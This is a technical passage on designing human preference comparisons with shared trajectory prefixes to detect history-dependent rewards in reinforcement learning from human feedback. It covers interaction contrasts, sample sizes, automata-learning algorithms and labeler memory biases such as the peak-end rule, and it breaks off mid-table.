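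A weakness of this design is that labelers choose their own prefix. Suppose half of labelers arrive in a competitive mood and half in a calm one, and nothing they watch changes their mood. Competitive labelers choose the aggressive option 90% of the time, and calm ones choose it 10% of the time. Among labelers who choose the aggressive option first, 90% are competitive, so the share who choose it again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Among those who choose the calm option first, only 18% choose the aggressive option second. The first clip seems to have a large effect on the second choice, although it has none.

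A model that allows moods to persist can account for this in principle. But in the simplest two-mood version that Bıyık derives, the chance of each mood depends only on the clip just watched, so a lasting mood would wrongly appear to be an effect of the clip. A simple precaution is to continue from a randomly selected option in some questions, regardless of the labeler's choice.

### Finding the lag by hiding part of the prefix

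The designer can also keep both suffixes fixed and change how much of the prefix the labeler sees. In the earlier comparison between the treasure and the rest spot, the agent picks up the key 30 steps before the fork. A labeler who cannot see the pickup assumes a 50% chance that the agent has the key, and so values the treasure at 0.5, the same as the rest spot. A labeler who sees the pickup values the treasure at 1.

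| Steps shown before the fork | Pickup visible? | Share choosing the treasure (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 50% |
| 20 | No | 50% |
| 40 | Yes | 73% |

The change between 20 and 40 steps suggests that something in those 20 steps matters. Further tests would give 50% at 29 steps and 73% at 30. The treasure comes ten steps after the fork, so the lag is 30 + 10 = 40 steps.

If there is a single jump in the 60-step prefix, repeatedly halving the range finds it in at most six tests. With 100 answers per test and a cut-off halfway between 50% and 73%, each test is wrong about 1% of the time. The whole search takes at most 600 answers.

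This method separates the pickup's effect on the treasure from the pickup's own reward, which the nested clips from the previous section did not. The extra steps come before both suffixes, so their own reward cancels. If labelers value the pickup at 0.4 and the treasure at 0.5 with or without a key, the preference stays at 50% however much of the prefix they see.

The size of the jump depends on what labelers assume about the steps they cannot see. If they assume a 90% chance that the agent has the key, the preference rises only from 69% to 73%, and detecting the change takes about 30 times as many answers. If they assume the agent certainly has the key, the preference does not change. The preference can therefore stay the same even when the past matters. This also happens if the key makes the treasure and the rest spot better by the same amount.

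The halving search doesn't suit gradual effects either. In the Charger task, treasure gives a larger reward after more charging, so showing more of the charging would raise the preference gradually. The designer should test several segment lengths and look for that gradual rise.

### Viewing time and similar options

A labeler who watches two complete 100-step trajectories sees 200 steps. If the trajectories share their first 60 steps, the labeler can watch that prefix once and then each 40-step suffix, for a total of 60 + 2 × 40 = 140 steps, or 30% fewer. In 10,000 steps, the labeler can then make 71 comparisons instead of 50. If the designer already knows that only the last 30 steps of the prefix matter to the comparison, the labeler can skip the earlier ones, which cuts the total to 110.

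The saving would matter little if people found it harder to choose between trajectories that look alike. Liu and colleagues took trajectories from every round of planning because they worried that those from the final round alone could be too similar for people to judge reliably.

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested a related problem with human labels on four simulated running and walking tasks. The labelers watched pairs of 50-step clips, each 1.5 seconds long, and chose the clip that did the task better. The clips in each pair differed in return by 500, 100 or 10, and the labelers gave 60 answers for each difference. Their labels matched the true ranking less often as the difference shrank. The labelers were the paper's authors, so people with less experience of the tasks might do worse.

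The logistic model predicts this result without assuming that similar clips are especially hard to compare. With β = 0.01, for example, labelers would choose the better clip 99% of the time when the returns differ by 500, 73% when they differ by 100, and 52% when they differ by 10. The experiment varied the difference in return, whereas sharing a prefix does not change the difference between the suffixes.

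Sharing a prefix does remove other differences that can make a choice easy for the wrong reason. By the earlier calculation for long clips, with β = 1, an answer carries about 14 times as much information about a small change in a suffix when the totals are equal as when unrelated prefixes put them 4 apart. That information is also proportional to β², so sharing the prefix would have to reduce β by a factor of almost 4 to cancel this advantage.

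Near-ties are still a risk when an algorithm chooses the suffixes. A common rule is to pick the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Mu and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, this rule favours pairs with similar returns. Their alternative also favours clips from behaviours with different expected returns. In a test on the Cheetah running task, a simulated labeler that could not tell close pairs apart could judge 48% of the pairs chosen this way, compared with 33% under the disagreement rule. On the Quadruped running task, the gain was smaller, from 25% to 29%. After a fork, the same idea would favour comparing the treasure with the rest spot over comparing two slightly different routes to the treasure.

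The best evidence that shared features can make choices easier comes from health economics. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly divided 3,320 Dutch adults into five groups. Each person chose 21 times between two descriptions of ill health, which covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The two descriptions differed on all five attributes in some groups and matched on three in others.

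| Attributes shared | Visual aid | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.7% | 1.00 |
| None | Shades of purple for severity | 9.8% | 1.01 |
| Three of five | None | 9.6% | 1.33 |
| Three of five | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.64 |
| Three of five | Shades of purple for severity | 7.3% | 1.67 |

Consistency in this table is a number that multiplies differences in value, as β does in the logistic model. Sharing three attributes raised it by a third. People were also less consistent than usual in their first three choices when no attributes were shared, but not when three were shared.

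Jonker and colleagues warn that too much sharing may waste questions, because a question gives no information about an attribute that is the same in both options. As a rough estimate, suppose the information about an attribute is proportional to β² in the questions where it differs. With three attributes shared, each attribute differs in 40% of questions, so the average information per question is 0.4 × 1.33², or 0.71 times as much as with no sharing. With the differences highlighted, it is 1.08 times as much. Higher consistency therefore roughly makes up for the lost information only when people can easily see what differs. This loss doesn't matter to a designer who wants to learn only about the steps after the fork.

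A later experiment found a less uniform benefit. In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of constructing the questions, with either none or two of the five attributes shared. They used a statistical model to estimate the proportion of their Australian respondents who considered all five attributes. Sharing raised this proportion under all four methods, with the smallest gain from 28% to 31% and the largest from 25% to 54%. But the easier questions did not hold everyone's attention. Under three of the methods, the estimated proportion who ignored every attribute also rose, from 9% to 23% under the method with the largest gain.

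These respondents could see both descriptions side by side and reread them. A labeler who watches a prefix and then two suffixes has to remember the prefix, which ended 40 steps earlier by the time the second suffix starts. The health results make it plausible that sharing a prefix raises β, but they don't measure the effect for video. A pilot could do so by asking about the same pairs of suffixes in two formats, one that shows the prefix once and one that plays both trajectories in full. Repeating each question would show which format gives more consistent answers. The highlighting result suggests marking the fork clearly in both formats, for instance with a coloured border that appears at step 61.

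## Crossing beginnings with endings to isolate the dependence

Comparisons after a single prefix cannot show that the key matters, so the designer has to repeat the choice between the treasure and the rest spot with an agent that reaches the fork without the key.

The crossed design uses two prefixes and two suffixes. In prefix p, the agent takes 60 steps to fetch the key, while in prefix q it wanders for 60 steps without fetching it. Both prefixes end in the same visible state. The agent then goes to the treasure (suffix u) or to the rest spot (suffix v). Joining each prefix to each suffix gives four trajectories. Labelers compare pu with pv and, separately, qu with qv.

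| Prefix | Treasure (u) | Rest spot (v) | Difference D | Share choosing the treasure (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (p) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| No key (q) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 27% |

The interaction contrast is how much the preference between the suffixes changes when the prefix changes:

D_p(u, v) − D_q(u, v) = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

The log-odds of choosing the treasure are βD, which is 1 after p and −1 after q. With unlimited answers, we can identify the difference between these log-odds, which is β times the contrast, or 2.

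### Why a Markov reward predicts no change

Under a Markov reward, the reward at each step of suffix u depends only on the state and action at that step. The trajectories pu and qu contain the same steps after the fork, so S(u | p) = S(u | q), and likewise S(v | p) = S(v | q). Therefore D_p(u, v) = D_q(u, v), and the contrast is zero. This is true of every Markov reward, so the designer does not need to know the rewards for the treasure and the rest spot.

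Labelers may also count what they expect to happen after a clip ends, as Assmus and colleagues assume. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) score a clip by its partial return plus V(s), the labeler's estimate of future reward from the final state s. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses this score in the logistic formula.

The contrast is still zero for these labelers if the reward is Markov. V adds the same amount to pu and qu because they end in the same state, and the same is true of pv and qv. This holds even if the labeler's estimates are completely wrong. The proof also covers labelers who judge by regret, as in the model from Knox and colleagues, because the regret for a step depends only on its state and action.

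However, V must depend only on the visible final state. If the clips stop before the agent reaches the treasure, someone who saw the pickup may expect a better future than someone who did not. Running every trajectory to the end of the episode avoids this.

The prefixes should have equal lengths because labelers may discount later rewards. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98, and p is 20 steps longer than q. Rewards after p then count 0.67 times as much as rewards after q. Even under a Markov reward, a 73% preference after q would become 66% after p.

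Prefixes of equal length also hide any effect of elapsed time. In Early and colleagues' Timer task, where the treasure changes from a penalty to a reward after step 50, two 60-step prefixes would give a contrast of zero. A designer who suspects that reward depends on elapsed time can compare prefixes of different lengths, for example 30 and 60 steps, and look for a reversal of preference that discounting cannot explain.

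A contrast of zero does not prove that the reward is Markov, because the subtraction cancels any effect of the key that is the same for both suffixes. The key could also matter only for a suffix that the study left out, such as opening a chest.

### How many answers the test needs

With n answers to a question, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 1 / (nP(1 − P)), where P is the true probability of choosing the first option. For two questions with independent answers, the variance of the difference in log-odds is the sum of the two variances. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The number of answers per comparison is therefore

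n = 2.80² × [1/(P_p(1 − P_p)) + 1/(P_q(1 − P_q))] / (difference in log-odds)².

*On sample size calculation based on odds ratio in clinical trials* (2002) derives formulas of this kind. Zarathu's *non inferiority superiority* gives code for a version with a margin, which is zero here.

In the key example, 1/(0.73 × 0.27) is about 5.1 for each question and the difference in log-odds is 2, so n = 7.85 × 10.2 / 4, or about 20. Other preferences can require far more:

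| Share choosing u after p | Share choosing u after q | Difference in log-odds | Answers per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27% | 2.00 | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.81 | 100 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.54 | 298 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.41 | 390 |
| 99.8% | 98.2% | 2.00 | 907 |

With β = 2, preferences of 60% and 50% correspond to a contrast of 0.2, a fifth of the contrast in the key example. Detecting it takes almost 20 times as many answers.

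The third row illustrates a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With balanced data, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, which quadruples the required sample size. If the interaction is also half as large, the required sample size quadruples again. Here, the main effect is the preference for the treasure, averaged across both prefixes. About 17 answers per comparison would be enough to show that labelers prefer the treasure overall, but 298 are needed to show that the preference is weaker without the key.

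The figure of 20 assumes that the answers are independent. Repeated answers from the same people, or about the same four recordings, need the correction for grouped answers described in the section on overlapping segments. Spreading the answers over many sets of recordings with different routes is safer.

### Why a reversal is stronger evidence

Suppose labelers choose the treasure 73% of the time after p and 65% after q. The treasure might be worth 1 with the key and 0.8 without it, or it might be worth 1 in both cases, with noisier answers after q. If β is 2 after p and 1.2 after q, a constant difference of 0.5 gives log-odds of 1 and 0.6, which correspond to 73% and 65%.

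A change in β of this size is plausible. In the health survey by Jonker and colleagues, a simpler layout raised consistency by about two thirds, the same proportional increase as from 1.2 to 2. Labelers might get bored by an aimless prefix or distracted by a complicated one.

The answers to these two questions cannot separate the explanations, because they determine only the product of β and the difference in value. When the amount of error varies, the resulting bias "can be very large", according to *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*.

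Noisier answers can't explain a reversed preference, because β is never negative. They can move a preference from 73% towards 50% but not past it. Random answers have the same limit. If labelers answered 30% of the questions after q at random, a 73% preference would fall to 66%. A habit of picking the clip on the left could push a preference past 50%, so the designer should randomise which clip appears there.

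A reversal also rules out another problem, which arises when labelers judge whole trajectories but do not respond evenly to differences in total reward. Suppose the perceived value of a trajectory is the square root of its total reward. The reward is Markov, with 1 for the treasure and 0.5 for the rest spot, but the agent collects coins worth 8 during p and nothing during q. The perceived differences are then

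- √9 − √8.5 = 0.08 after p;
- √1 − √0.5 = 0.29 after q.

With β = 5, labelers choose the treasure 60% of the time after p and 81% after q, even though the reward doesn't depend on the past. But they still choose it more often than the alternative after both prefixes, as they would under any transformation that gives higher totals higher perceived values.

Interactions often have this problem. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, describe a memory experiment in which waiting longer reduces recall by 0.30 after little study and by 0.16 after more study. Study and waiting time can have additive effects on memory strength and still produce this pattern if recall does not rise linearly with memory strength.

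The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a mentoring program that reduces resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The reduction is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59).

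*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a change of scale can remove any interaction unless its lines cross on a graph. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives a genetic example. If a gene increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another, its effect changes sign on every scale that preserves the order of the measurements.

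### Getting a reversal, or checking the noise

Whether a reversal appears depends partly on v, the value the designer chooses for the rest spot. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 with the key and 0.6 without it. If the rest spot is worth 0.5, the treasure is preferred 73% of the time with the key and 55% without it, so there is no reversal. If the rest spot is worth 0.8, those figures are 60% and 40%, and the preference reverses. The designer can look for a value between 0.6 and 1 by changing how long the agent stays at the rest spot, and a small pilot should show which length makes the two options nearly equal.

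Confirming a reversal takes more answers than confirming a difference, because each preference has to be distinguishable from 50%. For preferences of 73% and 27%, an 80% chance of confirming a reversal requires about 50 answers per comparison, compared with about 20 for a difference.

When no reversal is possible, a third suffix can help to measure the noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without a reward that is already known, and that β may vary from query to query. Suppose the agent does nothing in suffix w, and the designer is confident that the rest spot is worth 0.5 more than w whether or not the agent has the key. The two explanations for 73% and 65% then predict different answers after q:

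| Explanation | Treasure against rest spot | Rest spot against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are noisier without the key | 65% | 65% |
| The treasure is worth 0.8 without the key | 65% | 73% |

This method assumes the labeler is equally reliable on both questions after the same prefix. It also cannot detect a past event that scales every reward by the same factor, because that would look exactly like a change in β.

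Fitting a single β to all the answers does not solve the problem, because if β differs between prefixes, the shared value will be too high for one and too low for the other. In a simulation in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting β to 10 greatly overestimated how reliable the answers were, and the method inferred a poor reward.

### Where the design can fail

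A reversal does not show that the reward depends on the distant past if the prefixes end in different states. Suppose the agent is moving slightly more slowly at the end of q than at the end of p, and the designer replays the same actions from both states. The slower agent stops just short of the treasure and earns nothing, while both agents reach the rest spot. Labelers choose the treasure ending 73% of the time after p and 27% after q, the same rates as in the key example, even though the reward is Markov.

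To check for this, the designer can compare the recorded states step by step after the fork. If the recordings are videos, the designer can train a classifier to predict the prefix from the suffix alone. If its predictions on new recordings are better than chance, the suffixes differ in some way that might also affect the labelers.

"The same state" means the same in everything the reward model receives. If the recorded state includes what the agent is carrying, p and q end in different states, and a Markov reward for the treasure can depend on whether the agent has the key. The designer may then not need a model with memory.

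Near-unanimous answers make the contrast hard to measure. If the treasure is better by 3 after p and by 2 after q, the contrast is 1, as in the key example. Labelers then choose the treasure 99.8% of the time after p and 98.2% after q, and detecting the difference takes about 907 answers per comparison. With only 20 answers per comparison, everyone will most likely choose the treasure both times. Both estimated log-odds are then infinite, so the contrast can't be estimated from them. A better rest spot would solve this problem too.

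Some combinations may be impossible. If the treasure is behind a door that only the key opens, an agent without the key cannot perform suffix u. The designer could edit a video to show the agent walking through the locked door, but labellers might react to the impossible event. If the door is the only way in, the treasure's value without the key does not matter in practice, so the designer can drop that cell.

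Other combinations of beginning and ending are possible but rare. If each action in a 40-step suffix has the intended result 90% of the time, the agent completes the whole suffix in only about 1.5% of attempts. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, faced this difficulty when their agent had to produce specific sequences of events to learn a reward machine. They used a known model of the environment to calculate which actions were most likely to produce each sequence, or would produce it in the fewest steps on average. Their method works best when the agent can return to the start at any time. Specifying a suffix by its events, such as "reaches the treasure", instead of by every step also makes it easier to complete, but the suffixes after p and q may then differ slightly.

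Finally, people may forget the pickup or misjudge what they did not see. The next section explains how such errors can look like an interaction.

### Recovering what the contrast misses

The four trajectories have four totals, which give three independent differences. Comparing the suffixes after p gives one, and comparing them after q gives another. Neither shows whether fetching the key was worthwhile, because the two trajectories in each comparison share a prefix, so its value cancels.

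A comparison of pu with qu supplies the missing link. Its difference in total reward is

R(p) − R(q) + S(u | p) − S(u | q).

Suppose the detour to the key reduces the reward by 0.2 and nothing else in either prefix earns any reward. Then pu is better than qu by −0.2 + 1 − 0 = 0.8, and labelers choose pu 83% of the time. Together with the two comparisons after the fork, this comparison determines all four totals up to a shared constant, which is enough for an agent to choose among the four trajectories.

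The comparison does not show when the reward arrives. To separate the prefix's reward from the suffix's, the designer can also stop both trajectories at the fork and ask labelers to compare p with q. If labelers count only the reward so far, the difference is −0.2 and they choose p 40% of the time. Subtracting −0.2 from 0.8 gives 1, the amount the key adds to the value of the treasure.

The two rules in the previous section give the same results in comparisons after the fork. Under rule 1, the key makes the treasure worth 1. Under rule 2, the key also lowers the value of every suffix by 0.8.

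| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction contrast | 1 | 1 |
| Share choosing pu over qu | 83% | 50% |
| Share choosing p over q | 40% | 40% |
| Value the key adds to the treasure suffix | 1 | 0.2 |

Comparing the truncated clips, p against q, relies on the strong assumption that labelers judge the final state by its appearance. Both clips end with the agent in the same visible state, so under that assumption the state's value cancels. But labelers have just watched the agent fetch a key in one of the clips, and may expect that agent to do better.

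Suppose that, under rule 1, labelers imagine the best possible ending for each clip. They expect the agent with the key to earn 1 and the other agent to earn 0.5 by going to the rest spot. The clip with the key now seems better by −0.2 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.3, and labelers choose it 65% of the time instead of 40%. The subtraction gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, half the true value.

A reward model that ignores these expectations would reward the pickup itself. Marklund and Van Roy describe the same mistake in chess. A person may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because that helps to win the game. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model with separate terms for reward and expected future reward can recover the person's goals even when the person's expectations are wrong. In their model, expectations depend only on the final state, so using it here would require adding to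 that state whether the agent has the key.

The designer can also tell labelers that the episode ends at the fork, or continue both clips with the same ending, in which the agent stands still until time runs out. The second approach lets labelers see that no reward follows, but it assumes that standing still is worth the same with and without the key.

### From four trajectories to a table

A designer who does not know which past events matter can cross more prefixes with more suffixes. A table with m prefixes and n suffixes contains (m − 1)(n − 1) independent interaction contrasts, so four prefixes and five suffixes give 12. If the designer tests each contrast at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Dividing the 5% level by 12 keeps this chance below 5% but increases the number of answers needed per comparison in the key example from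 20 to 35.

If labelers add up rewards, every suffix has the same value after two prefixes that share a hidden state. The prefixes themselves may have earned different amounts, so their rows of totals differ only by a constant, and all the contrasts between the rows are zero. The designer can treat prefixes whose contrasts are all zero as one hidden state until a new suffix gives a nonzero contrast.

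The REMAP algorithm from Hsiung and colleagues chooses the prefixes and suffixes automatically. It builds on Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton through queries for the correct output of chosen sequences. REMAP instead uses queries about which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equal. It fills each cell of the table with a symbol rather than a number and gives equal sequences the same symbol.

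REMAP learns a machine whose output depends only on its current node. In the treasure example, the output is 1 if the agent has just reached the treasure with the key, and 0 otherwise. This machine needs three nodes, one more than the reward machine from the first section, because it uses a separate node for each combination of memory and output.

The algorithm starts with an empty prefix and an empty suffix. It also tries adding each single event to the prefix, but "key" alone and "treasure" alone both have output 0, so nothing distinguishes them. Suppose it proposes a one-node machine that always outputs 0. The teacher, a person or program that knows the correct answers, replies that "key, treasure" should give 1. REMAP then does the following:

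1. It adds "key" and "key, treasure" to the list of prefixes.
2. It notices that the empty prefix and "key" have the same row so far, but that adding "treasure" to each of them gives different outputs.
3. It adds "treasure" as a suffix, which separates the two prefixes.

The table now looks like this, with numbers in place of symbols:

| Prefix | No suffix | Suffix "treasure" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
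| Treasure | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 0 | 1 |
| Key, treasure | 1 | 1 |

REMAP treats two prefixes as the same hidden state if their rows match in every column. "Treasure" therefore leads to the same node as the empty prefix, and the table has three nodes. As in step 2, if two prefixes have matching rows, but adding event σ to each makes their rows differ in the column for suffix e, REMAP adds "σ, then e" as a new suffix. If adding an event to a prefix produces a row that no listed prefix has, REMAP adds the longer sequence as a new prefix. It proposes a machine only when neither rule applies.

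Hsiung and colleagues prove that the final machine is the smallest correct one. If it has n nodes, I possible input events and O possible outputs, and the teacher's corrections contain at most m events, then the table contains at most

(n + m(n + O − 1)) × (1 + I) × n

distinct sequences. With 4 nodes, 3 inputs, 2 outputs and corrections of up to 8 events, the three factors are:

- 4 + 8 × 5 = 44 prefixes;
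- 1 + 3 = 4 versions of each prefix, on its own and followed by each input;
- 4 suffixes.

The total is 44 × 4 × 4 = 704 sequences. REMAP sorts them without comparing every pair, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N ln N, where N is the number of sequences. In the experiments, the version with exact checks of each proposed machine needed about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, which would be about 980 for 704 sequences.

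The 14 test tasks come from two simulated grid worlds. In the four OfficeWorld tasks, the agent does jobs such as delivering coffee and mail or patrolling several rooms. In the ten CraftWorld tasks, it collects materials and makes objects in a set order while avoiding hazards. Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each task. With exact checks, it always learned the correct machine. A second version, which checked each proposed machine on a random sample of sequences, was more likely to learn the correct machine when the sample was larger.

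### What REMAP requires from the labeler

A program answered the questions in these tests and never contradicted itself. If a person chose the better sequence only 73% of the time, a designer taking a majority vote on each of 980 comparisons would need about 63 answers per comparison, or more than 60,000 in total, for a 95% chance that all 980 results are correct. Even this would not show that two sequences are equal, since any finite number of answers is consistent with a small difference. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

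REMAP also assumes that the teacher judges only the final output of a sequence. "Key, treasure" and "key, treasure, treasure" both end with output 1, so the teacher should call them equal. A labeler who adds up rewards would value them at 1 and 2. REMAP would then need a new node for every new total, although the agent's memory is the same.

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) addresses this with a related algorithm, QUINTIC, which can work with sums and discounted sums. Comparisons of totals do not always show which last step was worth more. Suppose adding a step to sequence A raises its total from 3 to 5, and adding a step to sequence B raises its total from 1 to 2. A's step is worth more. If the totals instead rise from 4 to 5 and from 1 to 3, B's step is worth more. In both cases, the four sequences (A and B, each with and without the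 added step) rank in the same order.

When QUINTIC cannot determine whether two steps have equal rewards, it assumes an answer and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction. It learned all 25 automata in its tests, but needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP on average. With a logistic labeler, the designer could avoid the ambiguity by comparing each sequence with its longer version, as with the 3-step and 4-step clips earlier, but would have to ask each question many times.

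Both algorithms also take the list of events as given, so, like captions, they cannot reveal a dependence on an event that nobody listed. The method of Shehab and colleagues needs no such list because it works from raw states, but it does not use comparisons.

Corrections may be the hardest requirement for a human study. Whenever REMAP proposes a machine, the teacher must find a sequence the machine gets wrong and supply the correct output. In the example with 704 sequences, this can happen up to five times, counting the final check. A person cannot check every possible sequence, so a study would have to use random samples. For a 95% chance that the final machine is wrong on no more than 5% of sequences, the five samples would need about 510 sequences in total. The person would have to know the correct output for each one, which is a different task from judging which of two sequences is better.

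## Telling the labeler's memory and guesses apart from the reward

Labelers can produce a nonzero interaction contrast even when the reward is Markov. They may remember some moments of a long clip better than others, or judge the clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends. Either can make their choice between two suffixes depend on the prefix.

### Giving more weight to recent steps

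A labeler who has watched 100 steps may mostly judge the last few. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests reward-learning algorithms on simulated labelers, includes a "myopic" labeler that behaves this way. It multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t), with γ = 0.9. The last step has a weight of 1, a step 10 steps earlier has a weight of 0.35, and a step 40 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.01. The formula is a guess about how people might behave, and *B-Pref* did not test it on people.

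Weights like these cannot create a false contrast if all the trajectories have the same length and the same fork. Let w(t) be the weight on step t. With a fork after step 60 of 100, the labeler's score for a trajectory is

Σ w(t)r(t) over steps 1 to 60 + Σ w(t)r(t) over steps 61 to 100.

Two trajectories with the same prefix have the same weighted sum of rewards over that prefix, so it cancels when they are compared. Under a Markov reward, the weighted sum over suffix u is the same after prefix p as after prefix q, because its steps occupy the same positions. The same is true of suffix v, so the preference between u and v is the same after both prefixes. This holds for any weights that depend only on position, including those of a labeler who remembers the opening best or stops paying attention halfway through.

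But a labeler who gives recent steps more weight can miss a real contrast. In the key example, the agent reaches the treasure or the rest spot at step 71 of 100. The myopic labeler gives that step a weight of 0.9^29, or 0.047, so the contrast shrinks from 1 to 0.047. With β = 2, the number of answers needed per comparison rises from 20 to about 7,000. If the episode ended at step 75, the weight would be 0.66 and about 41 answers would be enough. It therefore helps to end episodes soon after the event of interest, if the designer can choose when they end.

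### Judging by the peak and the end

Experiments suggest that when people judge an extended experience, the weight they give a moment also depends on what happens in it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 students to put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

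The longer trial contained all the discomfort of the shorter one plus some extra, so nobody who added up discomfort would choose it. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice with the peak-end rule. According to this rule, people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. The worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, but the longer trial had a milder end. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly decreased during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly.

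Most students remembered which trial was longer. On average they judged the durations correctly, but those judgments had little connection with their choices. The paper therefore attributes the neglect of duration to attention rather than a failure of memory.

Labelers watch somebody else's behaviour, so two studies of observers are closer to a comparison study than research on how people judge their own experiences. In an experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. The peak and final ratings together explained 94% of the variation in their judgments, and duration explained only 3% more. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, which fits the average of the peak and final ratings (8 and 6) but not the sum of all the ratings (15 and 19). In a study of colonoscopies, doctors and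 nurses who judged a patient's overall discomfort also gave most weight to the worst and last moments.

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) used film clips of about 20 seconds to two minutes. Each film had a short version and one about three times as long. Thirty-two people moved a slider to show how they felt during each clip and rated the whole clip afterwards. The sum of the peak and end ratings correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 on average for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With that sum controlled for, the correlation between duration and the overall rating was close to zero.

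In a second study, 96 people ranked the films after seeing all of them. Half knew in advance that they would rank the films and could judge each one as they watched, while the others had to rely on memory. Duration had about half as large an effect on the rankings of unpleasant films among those who relied on memory. A labeler who watches two clips in turn has to judge the first partly from memory, so randomising the order of the clips is a sensible precaution.

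The peak-end pattern is common. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled the research and found a large effect, stronger than the effects of an episode's duration or beginning. But other moments may also affect memory. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or one with up to three extra minutes of mild discomfort at the end. Patients in the longer procedure remembered less discomfort (4.4 versus 4.9 on a 10-point scale), as the peak-end rule predicts. Remembered discomfort, though, correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33).

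Whether labelers judge clips by average or peak reward matters for the design. When clips are the same length, judging by the average produces no false contrast, because the average is the sum divided by that length, but judging by the peak can produce one.

### A false contrast from a striking prefix

Suppose the reward is Markov and labelers score a trajectory as (peak + end)/2, where the peak is its highest single-step reward and the end is its last reward. Prefix p contains a step worth 10, such as finding a large jewel, and prefix q contains no reward. Suffix u has a peak of 5, suffix v has a peak of 1, and both end with a step worth 0.

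| Prefix | Score with u | Score with v | Difference | Share choosing u (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 10 (p) | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | 0 | 50% |
| No peak (q) | (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 2 | 88% |

After p, the jewel is the peak of both trajectories, so the suffixes don't affect the score. The interaction contrast is −2, and a model with memory could fit it by learning that nothing after a jewel earns reward. An agent trained on that model might stop working after it finds its first jewel.

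When the suffixes have equal ends, a higher peak in the prefix can only move the preference towards 50%, not reverse it. The example with the key is therefore fairly safe. If picking up the key is a striking moment, the peak-end rule predicts that the pickup will weaken the preference for the treasure, whereas the true dependence predicts that it will strengthen it.

This protection disappears when the two suffixes end with different rewards. Suppose v's reward of 1 now comes on its last step. After q, u scores 2.5 and v scores 1, so labelers choose u 82% of the time. After p, u scores 5 and v scores 5.5, so they choose u only 38% of the time. The preference reverses even though u earns 4 more than v after either prefix. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence for history dependence when both suffixes end with the same uneventful steps, such as the agent standing still, and when neither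 prefix contains a large reward.

### Guessing what happens next

Labelers may also count rewards they haven't seen, as in the model that adds the expected value of a clip's final state to its partial return. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this model with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 for each step on the way. Clip A has a partial return of −1 and ends at the left edge of the grid, while clip B has a partial return of −2 but ends nearer the treasure, on the right.

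If a labeler values the end of B at 8 and the end of A at 5, B wins 6 to 4. A labeler who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right might value the end of A at 9, so A would win 8 to 6. The two labelers have the same goal but give opposite answers because they have different beliefs about the grid. Marklund and Van Roy point to signs that such beliefs affect reward models. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the learned rewards partly reflected rewards that had yet to arrive.

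Guesses produce apparent history dependence when the prefix changes them. Suppose the treasure is in a chest that opens for any agent, so opening it is worth 1 with or without the key. Labelers don't know this and assume that the chest is probably locked. The clips in which the agent goes to the chest stop one step before it opens, while the clips with the rest spot show its full reward of 0.5. After watching the agent fetch the key, labelers expect the chest to open and value that ending at 1. Without the key, they give it a 20% chance of opening and value it at 0.2. With β = 2, they choose as follows:

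| Prefix | Share choosing the chest if the clip stops early | Share choosing the chest if the clip shows it open |
|---|---|---|
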